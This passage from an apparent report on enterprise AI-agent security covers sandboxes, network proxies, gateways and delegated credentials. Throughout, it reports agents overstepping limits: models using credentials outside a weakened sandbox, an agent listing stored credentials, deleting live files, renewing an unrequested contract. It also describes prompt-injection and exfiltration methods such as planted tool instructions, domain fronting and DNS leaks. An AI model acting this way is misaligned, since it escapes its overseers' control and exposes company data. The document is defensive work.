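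ContractWarden's network restriction can't make an exception for an approved destination, and a process can't remove its own label. If the harness runs under the same controls and reads a protected file's contents from a tool, it would presumably lose its connection to a remote model. The restriction therefore suits programs that process sensitive data locally better than it suits an agent that has to send that data to a remote model.

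### How sandboxes fail

Some failures happen before the sandbox takes effect. Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code acting on a project's settings before the user had said whether to trust the folder, and fixed the problem by making Claude Code wait for the answer. AgentBound has a smaller version of the same weakness because it installs a server's package before it closes the container's network access.

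Others come from exceptions to the sandbox. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command must run inside it. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive planted instruction or a tired user can get that process to make an exception. The first version of Cowork avoided this by running the whole agent inside the virtual machine, where nothing could exempt a command. But when the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working, so Anthropic moved the agent loop outside and kept only code execution inside.

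A sandbox can also work as configured and still let data out if an approved address accepts uploads to an attacker's account, which is a problem for egress rules. In Anthropic's case, the company had written the proxy involved, and it reports that established components such as gVisor and the hypervisor, which runs the virtual machine, held up better.

The operating system can have flaws too. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports new bugs in macOS and in the Linux component that verifies eBPF programs before they load. ActPlane and ContractWarden both depend on an uncompromised kernel, so a company that relies on kernel checks has to install kernel updates promptly and should add a virtual machine for high-risk work.

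How often an agent tries to cross these boundaries depends partly on the model. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5, 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

### What to set up first

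On a developer's laptop, the first step is to run the agent under an account without administrator rights, since those rights could let it switch off the other controls. The second is to turn on a sandbox that limits writing to the project folder, blocks reading of stored credentials, and allows network connections only to approved addresses. Administrators should also disable any option that lets the agent skip permission checks. Sophos found Claude Code running with such an option on a machine where it had also listed stored Windows credentials.

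EDR should stay on, with its credential rules intact, to catch what the sandbox misses. Local MCP servers should be isolated next, each in its own container where possible. For staff who don't read shell commands, a virtual machine is a better starting point than a sandbox with approval prompts.

Usually nobody is watching an agent on a server, so the boundary around it should be stronger from the start. Each task should get a fresh container with a separate kernel layer such as gVisor, or a virtual machine if the company can run one. The agent should have no root access and see only the folders the task requires. Kernel checks are worth adding after that, mainly to stop the agent from sending out private data it has to read, and to enforce rules about order, such as testing before a commit. They're less useful as a first step, because someone has to write the rules, and rules that are too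 broad will interrupt legitimate work.

### What the endpoint can't cover

Palo Alto Networks' *Your EDR is Blind to the Agentic Frontier* (2026), an article promoting the company's endpoint product, describes the endpoint as the only place with continuous visibility and control over AI. The claim has some basis for a coding agent on a managed laptop, where a kernel monitor can follow a script through every program it starts, including work that never touches the network.

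Endpoint controls don't cover agents that run elsewhere, such as GitHub's cloud coding agent, which Canale and Soulis exclude from the scope of their endpoint detector. Even a local agent can cause most of its effects inside remote services, as the uploads and database changes that ActPlane missed showed.

Coverage also depends on the operating system. ActPlane and ContractWarden run on Linux, and Cui and colleagues needed kernel version 6.15 to test ActPlane. Many developers use macOS or Windows, where vendors have to build on different features. A company whose laptops run different operating systems will get different limits on each system, even if one console displays the same policy for all laptops.

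Administrator rights remain a problem on any system. ActPlane's threat model excludes attackers who can control the kernel or its eBPF programs, and ContractWarden's excludes machines on which an attacker has root access. Developers often want administrator rights to install software, and an agent that runs under their account gets them too. Where a company can't take the rights away, it should run the agent in a virtual machine under a separate account, or move the work to a server that the developer doesn't administer.

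## Controls on the network path

The main reason to put limits on the network is that an agent with administrator rights can switch off the controls on its own laptop but can't reconfigure a proxy on another machine. The word "proxy" can mean an egress proxy, a tool gateway or a model gateway, which sits between an application and its model provider. Each type inspects and blocks different things.

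| Control | What it can read | What it can block | What the company must close off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egress proxy | The destination's name, plus the path and contents if it decrypts traffic | Connections to unapproved destinations | Every other route off the machine, including address lookups |
| Model gateway | Prompts, attached files and replies | Unapproved models, overspending, sensitive data in prompts | Direct connections to model providers, and provider keys in applications |
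| Tool gateway | Tool names, arguments and results | Tools and arguments outside the agent's role | Access to the same services through a shell, a spare token or a local MCP server |

### Egress proxies

To fetch a web page through an egress proxy, a program first sends the proxy the name of the host. The proxy checks the name against its list of allowed hosts. If the host is on the list, the proxy opens the connection and passes the encrypted data back and forth. Otherwise it refuses the request.

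The list of approved hosts has no effect on a program that can connect without the proxy. Claude Code sets the proxy's address in environment variables, which programs can ignore, so the operating system has to block connections that bypass the proxy. On Linux, the sandbox runs each command in a separate network namespace with no connection to the outside. On macOS, it blocks all connections except the one to the proxy by default. A database driver that ignores the variables therefore can't connect even to an approved host.

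Other designs close the direct route with a firewall. *Permission Denied* (2026), which tests coding agents in hardened environments, applies a firewall rule to the agent's user account, so the rule also covers any program the agent starts. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) covers agents on Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many servers. It blocks all traffic by default and lets the agent reach only the internal address-lookup service, the tool gateway and a model provider. It recommends rules that use hostnames because the numeric addresses of outside services change. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes the same problem with changing addresses in a healthcare setting.

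An address lookup can carry data out. If an agent looks up a host whose name contains a stolen password, the lookup reaches whoever runs that domain's name servers, even if the proxy then refuses the connection. The proxy in *Tracekit Box* (2026), a system that runs agents in small virtual machines, doesn't look up an unlisted name until someone has allowed it. For a listed name, it looks up the address once, checks it, and connects to that same address, so an attacker can't point the name somewhere else between the check and the connection.

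Allowlists vary widely in length. *Permission Denied* uses a fixed list of 205 domains that developers commonly need. *Caging the Agents* uses a separate, much shorter list for each type of agent: research agents can reach Anthropic, GitHub and the project tracker Linear, while operations agents can reach Anthropic, Slack and Telegram. Shorter lists leave agents fewer places to send data but block more legitimate work.

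*Avalon-M1* (2026), a reinforcement-learning paper, describes two proxy features that make short allowlists easier to use. The proxy can apply one policy while a sandbox installs its software, then switch to a stricter one before the agent runs its first command. It can also log the requests a rule would block without blocking them, so a security team can find missing entries before enforcing the rule.

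Claude Code's sandbox, which includes the proxy, is off by default. If a missing package stops the sandbox from starting, Claude Code runs commands without sandboxing. Developers can also add domains to the list. A company that relies on the proxy needs its administrators to change all three behaviours through centrally managed settings.

### Encrypted traffic

Nearly all web traffic uses TLS, which encrypts it between the program and the destination. A proxy that doesn't decrypt TLS can identify the host but not the page, file or message involved. The proxy also gets the host's name from the program making the request, which can hide its real destination through domain fronting. The program gives the proxy the name of an approved host, then requests a different site on the same hosting service inside the encrypted connection. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's built-in proxy is open to this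 because it doesn't decrypt traffic by default.

To read encrypted traffic, a proxy has to end the program's connection itself and open a second one to the destination. The program would normally refuse to continue because the proxy can't prove that it is the real site, unless the machine trusts a certificate authority (an issuer of digital certificates) that the proxy's operator controls. Someone therefore has to install that authority's certificate on the machine or inside the sandbox. Some programs keep their own list of trusted issuers or accept only one particular certificate, and they may need separate configuration or an exemption.

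The network layer depends partly on the endpoint, because a company can filter destinations for any device whose traffic it routes but can read the contents only where it can install its certificate. Anyone who steals the certificate authority's private key can impersonate websites to every machine that trusts that authority. *Tracekit Box* limits the damage by creating a new authority for each sandbox and restricting it to named hosts.

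A proxy that decrypts traffic can apply finer rules. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* checks the path and type of each request, so a rule could allow downloads from a package registry but refuse uploads to it. A decrypting proxy can also keep credentials away from the agent. When this feature is on in Claude Code, a command gets a placeholder instead of a token, and the proxy inserts the real token only in requests to approved hosts.

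*Tracekit Box* does much the same and also blocks the real value if it appears anywhere else in traffic the proxy reads, including in common encodings such as hex and base64. An agent that encrypted the value or sent it in pieces would probably get past this search. The placeholder gives better protection, because the agent never holds the value.

### Model gateways

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) reports that PayPal's model gateway serves more than 12,000 developers and handles roughly 200 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process) a day. Applications send their prompts to the gateway with an internal credential. The gateway checks whether the caller may use the requested model and has any budget left, then adds the provider's credential and forwards the prompt.

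For sensitive uses, the gateway also searches prompts for personal and payment data, using fixed patterns and a detection model that PayPal hosts itself. Depending on the policy, it blocks the prompt, masks the data, or replaces each value with a realistic substitute and restores the original in the reply. If the check can't finish, the gateway doesn't send the prompt. Sasidharan and colleagues say that detection accuracy varies with the type of data, so the check reduces leaks but doesn't rule them out.

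Such a gateway could have searched each prompt before it left the company and caught the production passwords that a coding assistant sent to an outside AI service. It is much less useful for controlling actions, because the harness carries them out elsewhere. PayPal's gateway records which tools a model called and leaves decisions about them to a separate tool gateway.

Keeping provider keys out of applications makes the gateway hard to bypass, because an application without a key can't call the provider directly. An employee could still bypass it with a personal account, so the egress proxy also has to block direct connections to model providers.

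Centralising access also concentrates risk. Sasidharan and colleagues call their gateway a high-value target because it handles credentials for every provider, and LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, has been compromised.

### Tool gateways

A tool gateway connects to the company's MCP servers on the agent's behalf and gives the agent a single list of tools. According to *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026), PayPal's gateway covers more than 100 internal servers and 2,000 tools, and can limit which of them each user can access.

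The gateway can intervene when the agent asks for the list of tools and again when it calls one. In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) built a gateway that does both. Each agent carries a signed token that contains its role. The gateway lists only the tools that role may use, and checks the role again at each call in case the model names a tool it was never shown.

Uppala compared the gateway with telling the model which tools were off limits. Three models worked through 200 tasks designed to get them to use a forbidden tool. In one, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override the access rules and issue a $5,000 refund. With no restrictions, the models chose a forbidden tool in 48.5% to 68.5% of tasks. They still did so in 4% to 37% of tasks with written instructions, and in none with the gateway.

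The zero follows from the design, since a model can't choose a tool that isn't on its list and the gateway would refuse the call anyway. The other figures are harder to generalise because Uppala used small models that are now old and forced them to pick a tool every time. The gateway also doesn't stop a model from using a permitted tool for a bad purpose.

How a gateway presents its tools can affect how often attacks succeed, even without access rules. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven MCP gateways in their default configurations. Four show the agent every tool at once, while the other three, called hierarchical, make the agent look tools up as it needs them. With GPT-5.4, attacks hidden in tools or their output succeeded 47.2% of the time through the first group and 30.9% through the hierarchical group. The agent completed about the same share of ordinary tasks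 with both.

The difference came almost entirely from attacks planted in the tools. An agent that never looks up a poisoned tool never reads the instructions in its description. Attacks planted in ordinary data, such as a customer record, succeeded about equally often through both kinds of gateway. Among the hierarchical gateways, Bifrost let through about 20% of the attacks planted in tools and Enkrypt about 41%, partly because Bifrost shortens tool descriptions and can accidentally cut off a malicious instruction. Each result comes from a single run.

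An attacker can steal data using only calls that the agent is permitted to make. For example, an agent may have good reasons to read confidential documents and to email people outside the company, but an attacker can get it to read a document and then email the contents out. In *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), the gateway records what the agent has done in a session and refuses combinations of actions on a prohibited list.

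Muruaga tested this by inserting the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, so the result didn't depend on whether the model could resist the attack. On AgentDojo, the benchmark used for KAIROS, the rate of successful data theft fell to zero from between 75% and 100%, depending on the type of task. The agent's completion rate for ordinary tasks also fell, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other. The protection covers only combinations that someone has listed.

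#### Delay and coverage

Several groups have measured the delay a gateway adds. They used different equipment and counted different things, so their figures give only a rough idea of its size.

| System | Added delay | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| PayPal's model gateway | 4 ms median, 11 ms at the 99th percentile | Simulated provider; time spent processing replies not counted |
| Uppala's tool gateway | 1.5 ms median, 4.4 ms at the 99th percentile | Listing tools on a single machine |
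| Cartograph's tool gateway | 5 ms, or 0.8% of the call | Ten trials on a local server |
| Muruaga's session check | 0.24 ms at the 99th percentile | The decision alone, on an idle machine |

*Cartograph* (2026), a system for finding tools, starts a new server for each call, which takes far longer than the gateway's own work. A gateway on another machine also adds network time. *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) gives modelled estimates of 30 ms for a typical call to a remote server and 62 ms for a call through a remote proxy. PayPal's figure covers only the core steps, so a search for sensitive data would add to it. Even so, a model usually takes between half a second and 30 seconds to reply, according to Uppala, so few users would notice any of these delays.

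A long tool list slows gateways that show every tool much more than hierarchical ones. In *GatewayBench*, adding 1,500 irrelevant tools raised the text processed at each step from 8,300 tokens to 233,300 for gateways that show every tool, and from 9,100 to 12,600 for hierarchical ones. Average task time rose from 20.8 to 64.1 seconds with the first kind and from 30.1 to 38.7 seconds with the second. A company with a few dozen tools can choose between them on other grounds.

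There is less evidence on coverage. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examined the source code of 11 agent harnesses and found that eight support MCP. One of the other three, Pi, omits it on principle and has developers write command-line tools instead. The count doesn't measure how much each harness uses MCP, and one that supports it may still do most of its work through a shell.

Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, compared 12 published MCP defences with their own list of 23 kinds of attack and found that none covered more than 34% of the threats. They ran no attacks, so the figure supports using more than one defence but can't be used to predict how many attacks any of them would stop.

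### The argument that controls belong on the network

*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest argument for network controls. It argues that defences relying on the agent's own judgement, such as safety instructions in a prompt or extra training, are weak because the agent has to restrain itself, so an attacker who can manipulate the model can manipulate the defences too. Network engineers have dealt with untrusted machines for decades by enforcing rules on the traffic between them.

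Tran and colleagues propose pairing each agent with a sidecar, a separate program that intercepts everything the agent tries to do outside itself, including tool calls, web requests, file access and messages to other agents. The sidecar sends a request to a rule engine if a fixed rule, such as a list of permitted tools, can settle it. If the answer depends on context, the request goes to a semantic check that uses the user's intent, the sensitivity of the data and the agent's recent actions. The sidecar then allows the request, removes part of it, blocks it or asks a person to decide.

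A central control plane, which the agent can't reach, writes the rules and sends them to the sidecars. By default, an agent can't send any data. For each task, it gets permission to send a certain type of data to a certain destination for a stated purpose. Medical details could go to a health application but not to a restaurant-booking service, even if the agent may contact both. An ordinary egress proxy can't make that distinction, because it checks only the destination.

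#### The end-to-end argument

As Tran and colleagues read it, the end-to-end argument, a network design principle that Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark published in 1984, is compatible with the proposal. The proposal seems to contradict it because engineers often shorten the principle to "keep the network dumb". Tran and colleagues take it to mean that a function belongs at the endpoints when only the endpoints can carry it out correctly and completely. For control over what an agent sends out, they take the endpoint to be the agent itself. An agent that an attacker can manipulate can't reliably block its own leaks, so the principle gives no reason to leave that job to the agent.

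This is a good argument for putting the enforcer outside the agent, but it doesn't show that the enforcer has to be on the network. The sandboxes and kernel checks on a laptop are also outside the agent. The proposed sidecar needs controls like these because file access usually doesn't cross the network. The same reasoning can also support enforcement in the service the agent calls, such as a payment system that enforces its own threshold.

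The design may therefore be best understood as a general checkpoint that runs on the network where possible. Tran and colleagues describe it but report no experiment, so there is no evidence yet of how many attacks it would stop or how much ordinary work it would interrupt.

The paper acknowledges several limits of its design. The semantic check depends on context supplied by the agent, so an attacker could falsify that context and get a bad request approved. The sidecar has no control over data once an outside service has received it. The design covers what an agent sends, and checking what it receives would be much harder because a malicious sender can hide or fake the information the check needs. Agents also create sub-agents and take on new tools while they work, which rules written in advance don't handle well.

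### A version built from ordinary parts

In July 2026, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which supports open-source infrastructure software, published a post describing a much simpler way to put a boundary around an agent without buying anything new. Requests to the agent come in through NGINX, a common web server and proxy, and the agent's own requests have to go out through it. Firewall rules drop all other outgoing traffic.

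NGINX also records every request in the format of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring data. A company can send these records to its existing security monitoring system and match a user's request with the outside calls that followed.

The author tried the design on a single server with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and a model running locally. An example configuration blocked every site except nginx.org and duckduckgo.com. The post reports no attacks or measurements, and it promotes NGINX. The test shows that the parts work together and a small team could assemble them.

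The proxy covers only the fixed-rule half of what Tran and colleagues propose and doesn't take the data's purpose into account. The author acknowledges that limiting where an agent can connect doesn't make its decisions correct. The proxy is also another component that someone has to secure and monitor.

### Approved destinations

Data can leave through a domain that the company has approved. Docker's agent sandbox filters traffic by domain, and Docker warns that allowing github.com allows everything on it, including pages that other users control. An agent could put a customer list in a stranger's repository without breaking the rule. Anthropic gives the same warning about Claude Code.

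Decrypting the traffic lets a company narrow the rule from a whole site to its own project's pages on that site. This doesn't solve the problem of services that contact other sites on the agent's behalf. *Tracekit Box* notes that the public download services for the Go programming language can relay data from an agent's workspace this way.

*Avalon-M1* found a related problem with incoming data. The Go download service offered later versions of the code that an agent was supposed to fix, so the agent could have downloaded the fix. A private copy of the approved packages would avoid both problems if someone kept it up to date.

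Traffic to the model provider is harder to control because the agent can't work without it. An attacker could plant an instruction to upload files to their account with the same provider, and include the key. A host name rule would allow the upload because both accounts use the same host, but a proxy that decrypts the traffic can block it by rejecting every key except the company's.

### Local damage and shell commands

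An egress proxy or a tool gateway would not have helped the developer whose agent deleted live files through folder links, because the deletion happened entirely on the laptop. A model gateway might have carried the cleanup command in one of the model's replies, but the command didn't mention the links.

Drihem (2026), in *The Key Layer in AI Security*, generalises from cases like this, arguing that a proxy has nothing useful to inspect when the agent, the model and the MCP servers all run on one machine. Drihem's employer, Prompt Security, sells sensors for endpoints and browsers. The argument is right about local damage but weaker for data theft, because stolen data usually has to cross the network, where an egress proxy can refuse the connection.

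Shell commands create a different gap. Suppose a tool gateway forbids an agent to delete cloud databases. If the laptop also has the cloud provider's command-line program and a stored login, the agent can delete one from the shell without going through the gateway. The egress proxy handles the connection but may be able to read only the cloud provider's domain name, and blocking that domain would also block the agent's other work with the provider.

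Some built-in proxies cover only part of an agent's traffic. Claude Code's proxy covers shell commands but not the agent's own web tools or local MCP servers. A company that wants one boundary around all of these can run the whole Claude Code process inside a container or virtual machine and filter the traffic there, as Anthropic suggests.

The cloud database also needs protection at its own end. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, only the tool servers behind the gateway hold credentials that allow changes, and the agent has no network route to the cluster's management interface. A shell command run by the agent therefore can't log in to make changes or connect to that interface.

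### Vendor-hosted agents

A company whose agent runs on a vendor's servers has to rely on the vendor's network controls. GitHub's firewall for its Copilot cloud agent is on by default and allows a recommended list of sites for downloading software. Administrators can add sites or single paths, switch off the recommended list, and stop individual projects from adding their own exceptions. When the firewall blocks a request, GitHub posts a warning in the pull request that shows the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it.

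The firewall and its approved list cover only processes that the agent starts through its shell tool, not MCP servers or the setup steps that run beforehand. GitHub also warns that sophisticated attacks may get past the firewall.

The company keeps more control over tools it hosts itself. If a vendor's agent can reach the company's customer database only through the company's tool gateway, the gateway can refuse calls and limit how many records each one returns, wherever the agent runs.

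## Controls through identity and permissions

A company decides what an agent's credential allows, even when a vendor runs the agent. It first has to decide whether that credential should belong to the agent or to the employee who started the agent.

### Borrowed logins

A coding agent that uses a developer's login can do everything the developer can do. If the agent merges a faulty change, the repository's log shows that the developer merged it. To cut off the agent, the security team has to lock out the developer too.

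*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, calls this impersonation and argues for delegation instead. Under delegation, the agent has its own identity and can prove that a particular person gave it particular rights. The repository can then let the developer merge changes but refuse the same request from the agent. The security team can also withdraw the agent's access without affecting the developer's.

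*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. An API key is a fixed string that a service accepts from anyone who has it, so if several agents share one, the service can't tell them apart.

Delegation is hardest to apply to agents that operate a web browser. South points out that these agents bypass the controls on a service's programming interface because they click through the same pages as a person. If the user is already logged in, the agent's activity looks like an ordinary session. A company can reduce the risk by giving the agent a separate account with few rights, where the service allows it.

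### From the agent's identity to revocation

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how delegation can work with existing standards. Its writers, whose employers include AWS, Okta, OpenAI and Ping Identity, some of which sell identity services, prepared it as a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. By September 2026, an IETF working group had adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version, which is still in progress and not yet a standard.

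If an accountant asks an agent to pay this week's approved invoices, the agent first needs its own identity. When its process starts, a provisioning service checks evidence such as where the process is running and which software it contains, then issues a short-lived credential that links the agent's identifier to a cryptographic key. The agent can prove that it holds the key without sending it, so an attacker gains nothing by copying the identifier. Kasselman and colleagues advise against static API keys because they lack this protection. They also rule out giving the language model access to any credential, since a planted instruction could make the model reveal it.

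The accountant then delegates some rights to the agent. The agent sends the accountant's browser to the authorization server, the part of the identity system that issues tokens. The accountant logs in there, sees what access the agent has requested and approves it. The server returns a code, which the agent exchanges for a token after proving its own identity.

A delegated token is a short-lived credential that identifies both the agent and the person it acts for, such as an accountant. It also lists the services that may accept it and its permissions, called scopes. A payment system that receives the token has to consider both identities. For example, it could let the accountant pay up to $50,000 directly but only up to $1,000 through the agent.

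If a single token worked everywhere, any service that received it could pose as the agent elsewhere. OpenAI therefore recommends that the agent exchange its task-wide token for narrower credentials, each limited to one service and one action. The invoice agent would get one credential for reading invoices and another for making payments.

The current Model Context Protocol rules, *Authorization* (2026), apply the same principle to tool servers. A client must state which server it wants a token for, and that server must reject tokens meant for any other. The server may not pass the agent's token on to another service, such as the accounting system, but it can exchange that token for a new one to call the service.

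Inside the payment service, the request may pass through several programs. For this stage, Kasselman and colleagues recommend transaction tokens, which can fix details such as the amount so that an attacker who finds a token in a log file can't reuse it for a larger payment.

The payment system then makes the final decision. It checks the token's expiry time, intended service, identities and scopes, and applies its own rules, such as a spending limit.

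To withdraw access, an administrator tells the authorization server to stop issuing tokens to the agent. Tokens the agent already holds are harder to cancel. Some services verify a token without contacting the authorization server, so they may keep accepting it until it expires. Kasselman and colleagues suggest that services subscribe to security notices and drop a token once they learn it is no longer valid. An administrator also has to revoke any refresh token, because the agent can use it to get new tokens without asking the user again. Revoking credentials doesn't stop a task that is already running, so responders need a separate way to stop it.

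### Gaps in the current standards

South considers OAuth adequate for an agent that works inside one company while its user is present. It fits less well when an agent crosses company boundaries, keeps working after the user leaves, or serves several people at once. For example, an agent in a group chat may receive requests from a manager and an intern with different permissions. South found no widely used protocol for that case.

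MCP's authorization rules are optional and cover servers that an agent reaches over HTTP. A local server that communicates directly with the agent's program should instead take its credentials from the local environment. On a developer's laptop, the credential may well be a long-lived key in a settings file.

MCP also lets an agent's permissions grow during a task. If its token lacks a required scope, the server can specify the missing scope, and the client then requests a new token with the old scopes plus the new one. The user doesn't have to approve the old scopes again, but the agent's token can become broader over a long session. A company can limit this growth by starting a new session for each task.

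The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that oversees MCP, expects many companies to connect these rules to the OAuth and identity systems they already run. A company with a working identity system can therefore start using delegated tokens before the IETF finishes its work.

NIST began a project on agent identity in February 2026 with a concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues' *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. In October, NIST published ten principles in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). They call for each agent to have an identity traceable to whoever launched it, and access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. They also require a record of the agent's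 actions that the agent can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle, and it plans a practice guide.

The IETF draft by Kasselman and colleagues doesn't accept a user's approval click inside the agent's own interface as authorization, because the agent's software may be at fault. The authorization server has to record the approval, for example after sending a request to the user's phone. This makes approvals harder to fake but doesn't make people read requests more carefully, and South expects users to face thousands of them and approve them by reflex.

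### What an OAuth scope can't express

A scope usually covers a type of action, such as reading files or making transfers. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is a problem, using the task "transfer $100 from my account to Bob". Under OAuth, the bank asks the user whether the agent may make transfers. Once the user agrees, the token doesn't specify that the agent may make only one transfer, of $100, to Bob.

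Narrower scopes don't solve this. A bank would need a separate scope for every combination of amount and recipient, and some amounts, such as "a quarter of my Citi balance", aren't known when the user gives permission, so nobody can define a scope for them in advance. A newer OAuth extension lets a request include the exact amount and recipient, but then the user has to approve every call, including calls with intermediate values that the user never mentioned.

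#### Permission tied to the task

Sharma and colleagues propose PAUTH, a system in which the user's task serves as the permission. In their example, a user wants to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. The user signs the text of the task so that the agent can't change it, and both banks receive a copy.

Each bank uses its own language model to translate the task into a short program in a restricted form of Python. Ordinary code then extracts a slice, Sharma and colleagues' term for the part that determines each call the bank should expect. The slice for Chase allows one transfer, to the Citi account, for a quarter of the balance that Citi reports, and only if that balance is over $1,000.

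Chase also needs proof of the balance, because it doesn't trust the agent to report it. When the agent asks Citi for the balance, Citi returns $1,200 in a signed record showing where the number came from. The agent includes this record when it asks Chase to transfer $300. Chase checks Citi's signature, confirms that $1,200 is more than $1,000, and divides it by four to check the $300. If an attacker got the agent to request $301, or to send the money to someone called John, Chase would ask the user whether to allow it.

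The system uses the language model only at the start, to translate the task. Its input contains the task and descriptions of the available tools but no web pages or documents, so an attacker can't use those to plant instructions. After that, fixed rules check each call. If the translation fails, the rules permit nothing, and every call goes to the user.

#### Results on 100 tasks

Sharma and colleagues built their test on AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions used for KAIROS. They collected 100 ordinary tasks in banking, Slack, travel, office work and shopping, then wrote 634 calls that departed from those tasks, for example by changing the recipient of a payment, using a tool the task didn't need, or skipping a condition.

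| Version of the tasks | Tasks completed without asking the user | Unwanted calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 71 of 100 | 634 of 634 |
| Reworded to include every detail | 100 of 100 | 634 of 634 |

"Blocked" means that PAUTH asked the user to approve the call, so a tired user could still approve an unwanted one. But PAUTH would ask much less often than a system that required approval for every call. Of the 100 tasks, 44 needed at least three calls and 26 needed at least five.

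The perfect score on reworded tasks depends on how they were reworded. One original task asked the agent to invite a new colleague to Slack and add her to the "necessary channels". The details were in a message from Bob. The new version gives her name, her email address and two channels. In practice, the agent would have to read Bob's message and write the new version itself, so an attacker who altered the message could get the wrong address into the task. PAUTH relies on the user to notice this before signing.

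GPT-4.1 did most of the translation, and three other models gave correct results on the parts of the test they tried. The tasks were mostly clear and self-contained, so longer ones would probably cause more errors. Sharma and colleagues expect most errors to produce an extra question for the user, because a faulty rule would let a bad payment through only if it matched the attacker's exact amount and recipient.

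Running the model cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task on average, and each service pays its own share. Adoption is a bigger obstacle because the services that receive the calls have to run PAUTH. A company could instead run a trusted proxy that checks calls and turns the permitted ones into ordinary OAuth requests. The proxy would hold the OAuth tokens, so an attacker who took it over could bypass the checks. Services also see the text of the user's task, which a company may not want to share with every supplier.

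### Limits at the resource itself

Many services already have simpler limits that a company can switch on. A payment system can require a second approval above a certain amount. A code repository can block merges into its main branch until the tests pass and another person has reviewed the change.

These limits serve a different purpose from PAUTH. Sharma and colleagues point out that a $500 spending cap doesn't entitle an agent to pay $499 when the user asked for $100. The cap still limits the loss if a user approves a bad payment or an attacker steals a token.

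A resource-side limit meets the three requirements for an enforcement point unusually well. It covers every route to the resource, including tool gateways, shell commands, browsers and vendors' servers. The agent can't change the rule as long as its token doesn't grant administrator rights, and a threshold or a merge rule is simple enough to test.

OpenAI gives the example of a coding agent fixing a parser bug in a repository where a file contains instructions to install an unapproved software package and disable a security test. The agent may follow the instructions and propose the change, but repository and package rules keep the change out of production, so the company loses some time on a bad proposal.

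The rules have to cover repeated actions as well as single ones. An agent with a limit of $1,000 per payment could make 50 payments of $900, so the payment system also needs a limit on the daily total. It can track each agent's total only if each agent has its own identity.

Read access needs a different kind of limit because a service can't take back data it has released. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that prepares a report from company records. Permission to read the records doesn't include permission to send them to an outside processing service, so the two need separate decisions. A customer database can limit how many records the agent reads, but the egress proxy or the receiving service has to control where they go next.

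Companies can use only the limits that a vendor provides, and some business applications have few. If an application has no approval step for a dangerous action, the company can deny the agent permission to take that action and leave it to an employee.

### The subscription renewal

An action can pass all the usual checks even if nobody asked for it, as when OpenAI's invoice agent tried to renew a subscription contract.

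| Check | Result for the renewal |
|---|---|
| Is this the company's agent? | Passes |
| Did the accountant delegate payments to it? | Passes |
| Does the token's scope include payments? | Passes |
| Are the vendor and amount permitted? | Passes |
| Does the payment match an invoice that a person approved? | Fails |
| Is the payment part of the signed task, as under PAUTH? | Should fail and go to the accountant |

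A company is likely to have the first four checks. The fifth is an ordinary accounting rule that the payment system could enforce without being designed for AI. It works only if the agent can't approve invoices, because the vendor might send a genuine invoice for the renewal.

The last result is a prediction from PAUTH's design, since Sharma and colleagues didn't test this case. It also depends on how the user words the task. "Pay this week's approved invoices" doesn't permit a renewal, but "keep invoice processing running" might. PAUTH assumes that the user has already settled such ambiguities.

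Someone therefore has to turn the purpose of the task into conditions that a system can check. The IETF draft leaves this step out of its scope. OpenAI recommends that an agent pause and request a new decision when a legitimate task goes beyond its original limits. Here, the person who signs contracts would have to approve the renewal, and an employee would be expected to get the same approval.

### Delegation from one agent to another

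An agent may pass part of its work to another agent, which may do the same. The safe rule is that no agent can pass on more authority than it has. If an assistant may read 20 records and draft a report, it can let a reviewing agent read the draft, but it can't give the reviewer access to records that the assistant can't read.

OAuth wasn't designed for long chains of this kind. Otsuka and colleagues find that it handles one step of delegation well but that no deployed standard verifies a whole chain. A service at the end may therefore be able to check the last agent's token but not whether each earlier agent had the right to pass on its permissions.

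In some research systems, each agent can add restrictions to a token before passing it on, and cryptography prevents the next agent from removing them. Zhou and Zhang warn that a language model sometimes chooses the initial permissions. In that case, the cryptography preserves whatever the model chose, including any permissions the task doesn't need.

The contents of an ordinary token don't change after the authorization server issues it. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) of Huawei instead propose a central record of who has delegated what to whom. A delegation can carry a condition, such as "only from inside the corporate network", which the system checks on every request. The agent also needs permission under the company's existing access rules. Ibrahim and Li prove that their method preserves those rules and measure its speed on synthetic data, but neither result shows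 how well it works with real agents. The method also makes every request depend on the central service.

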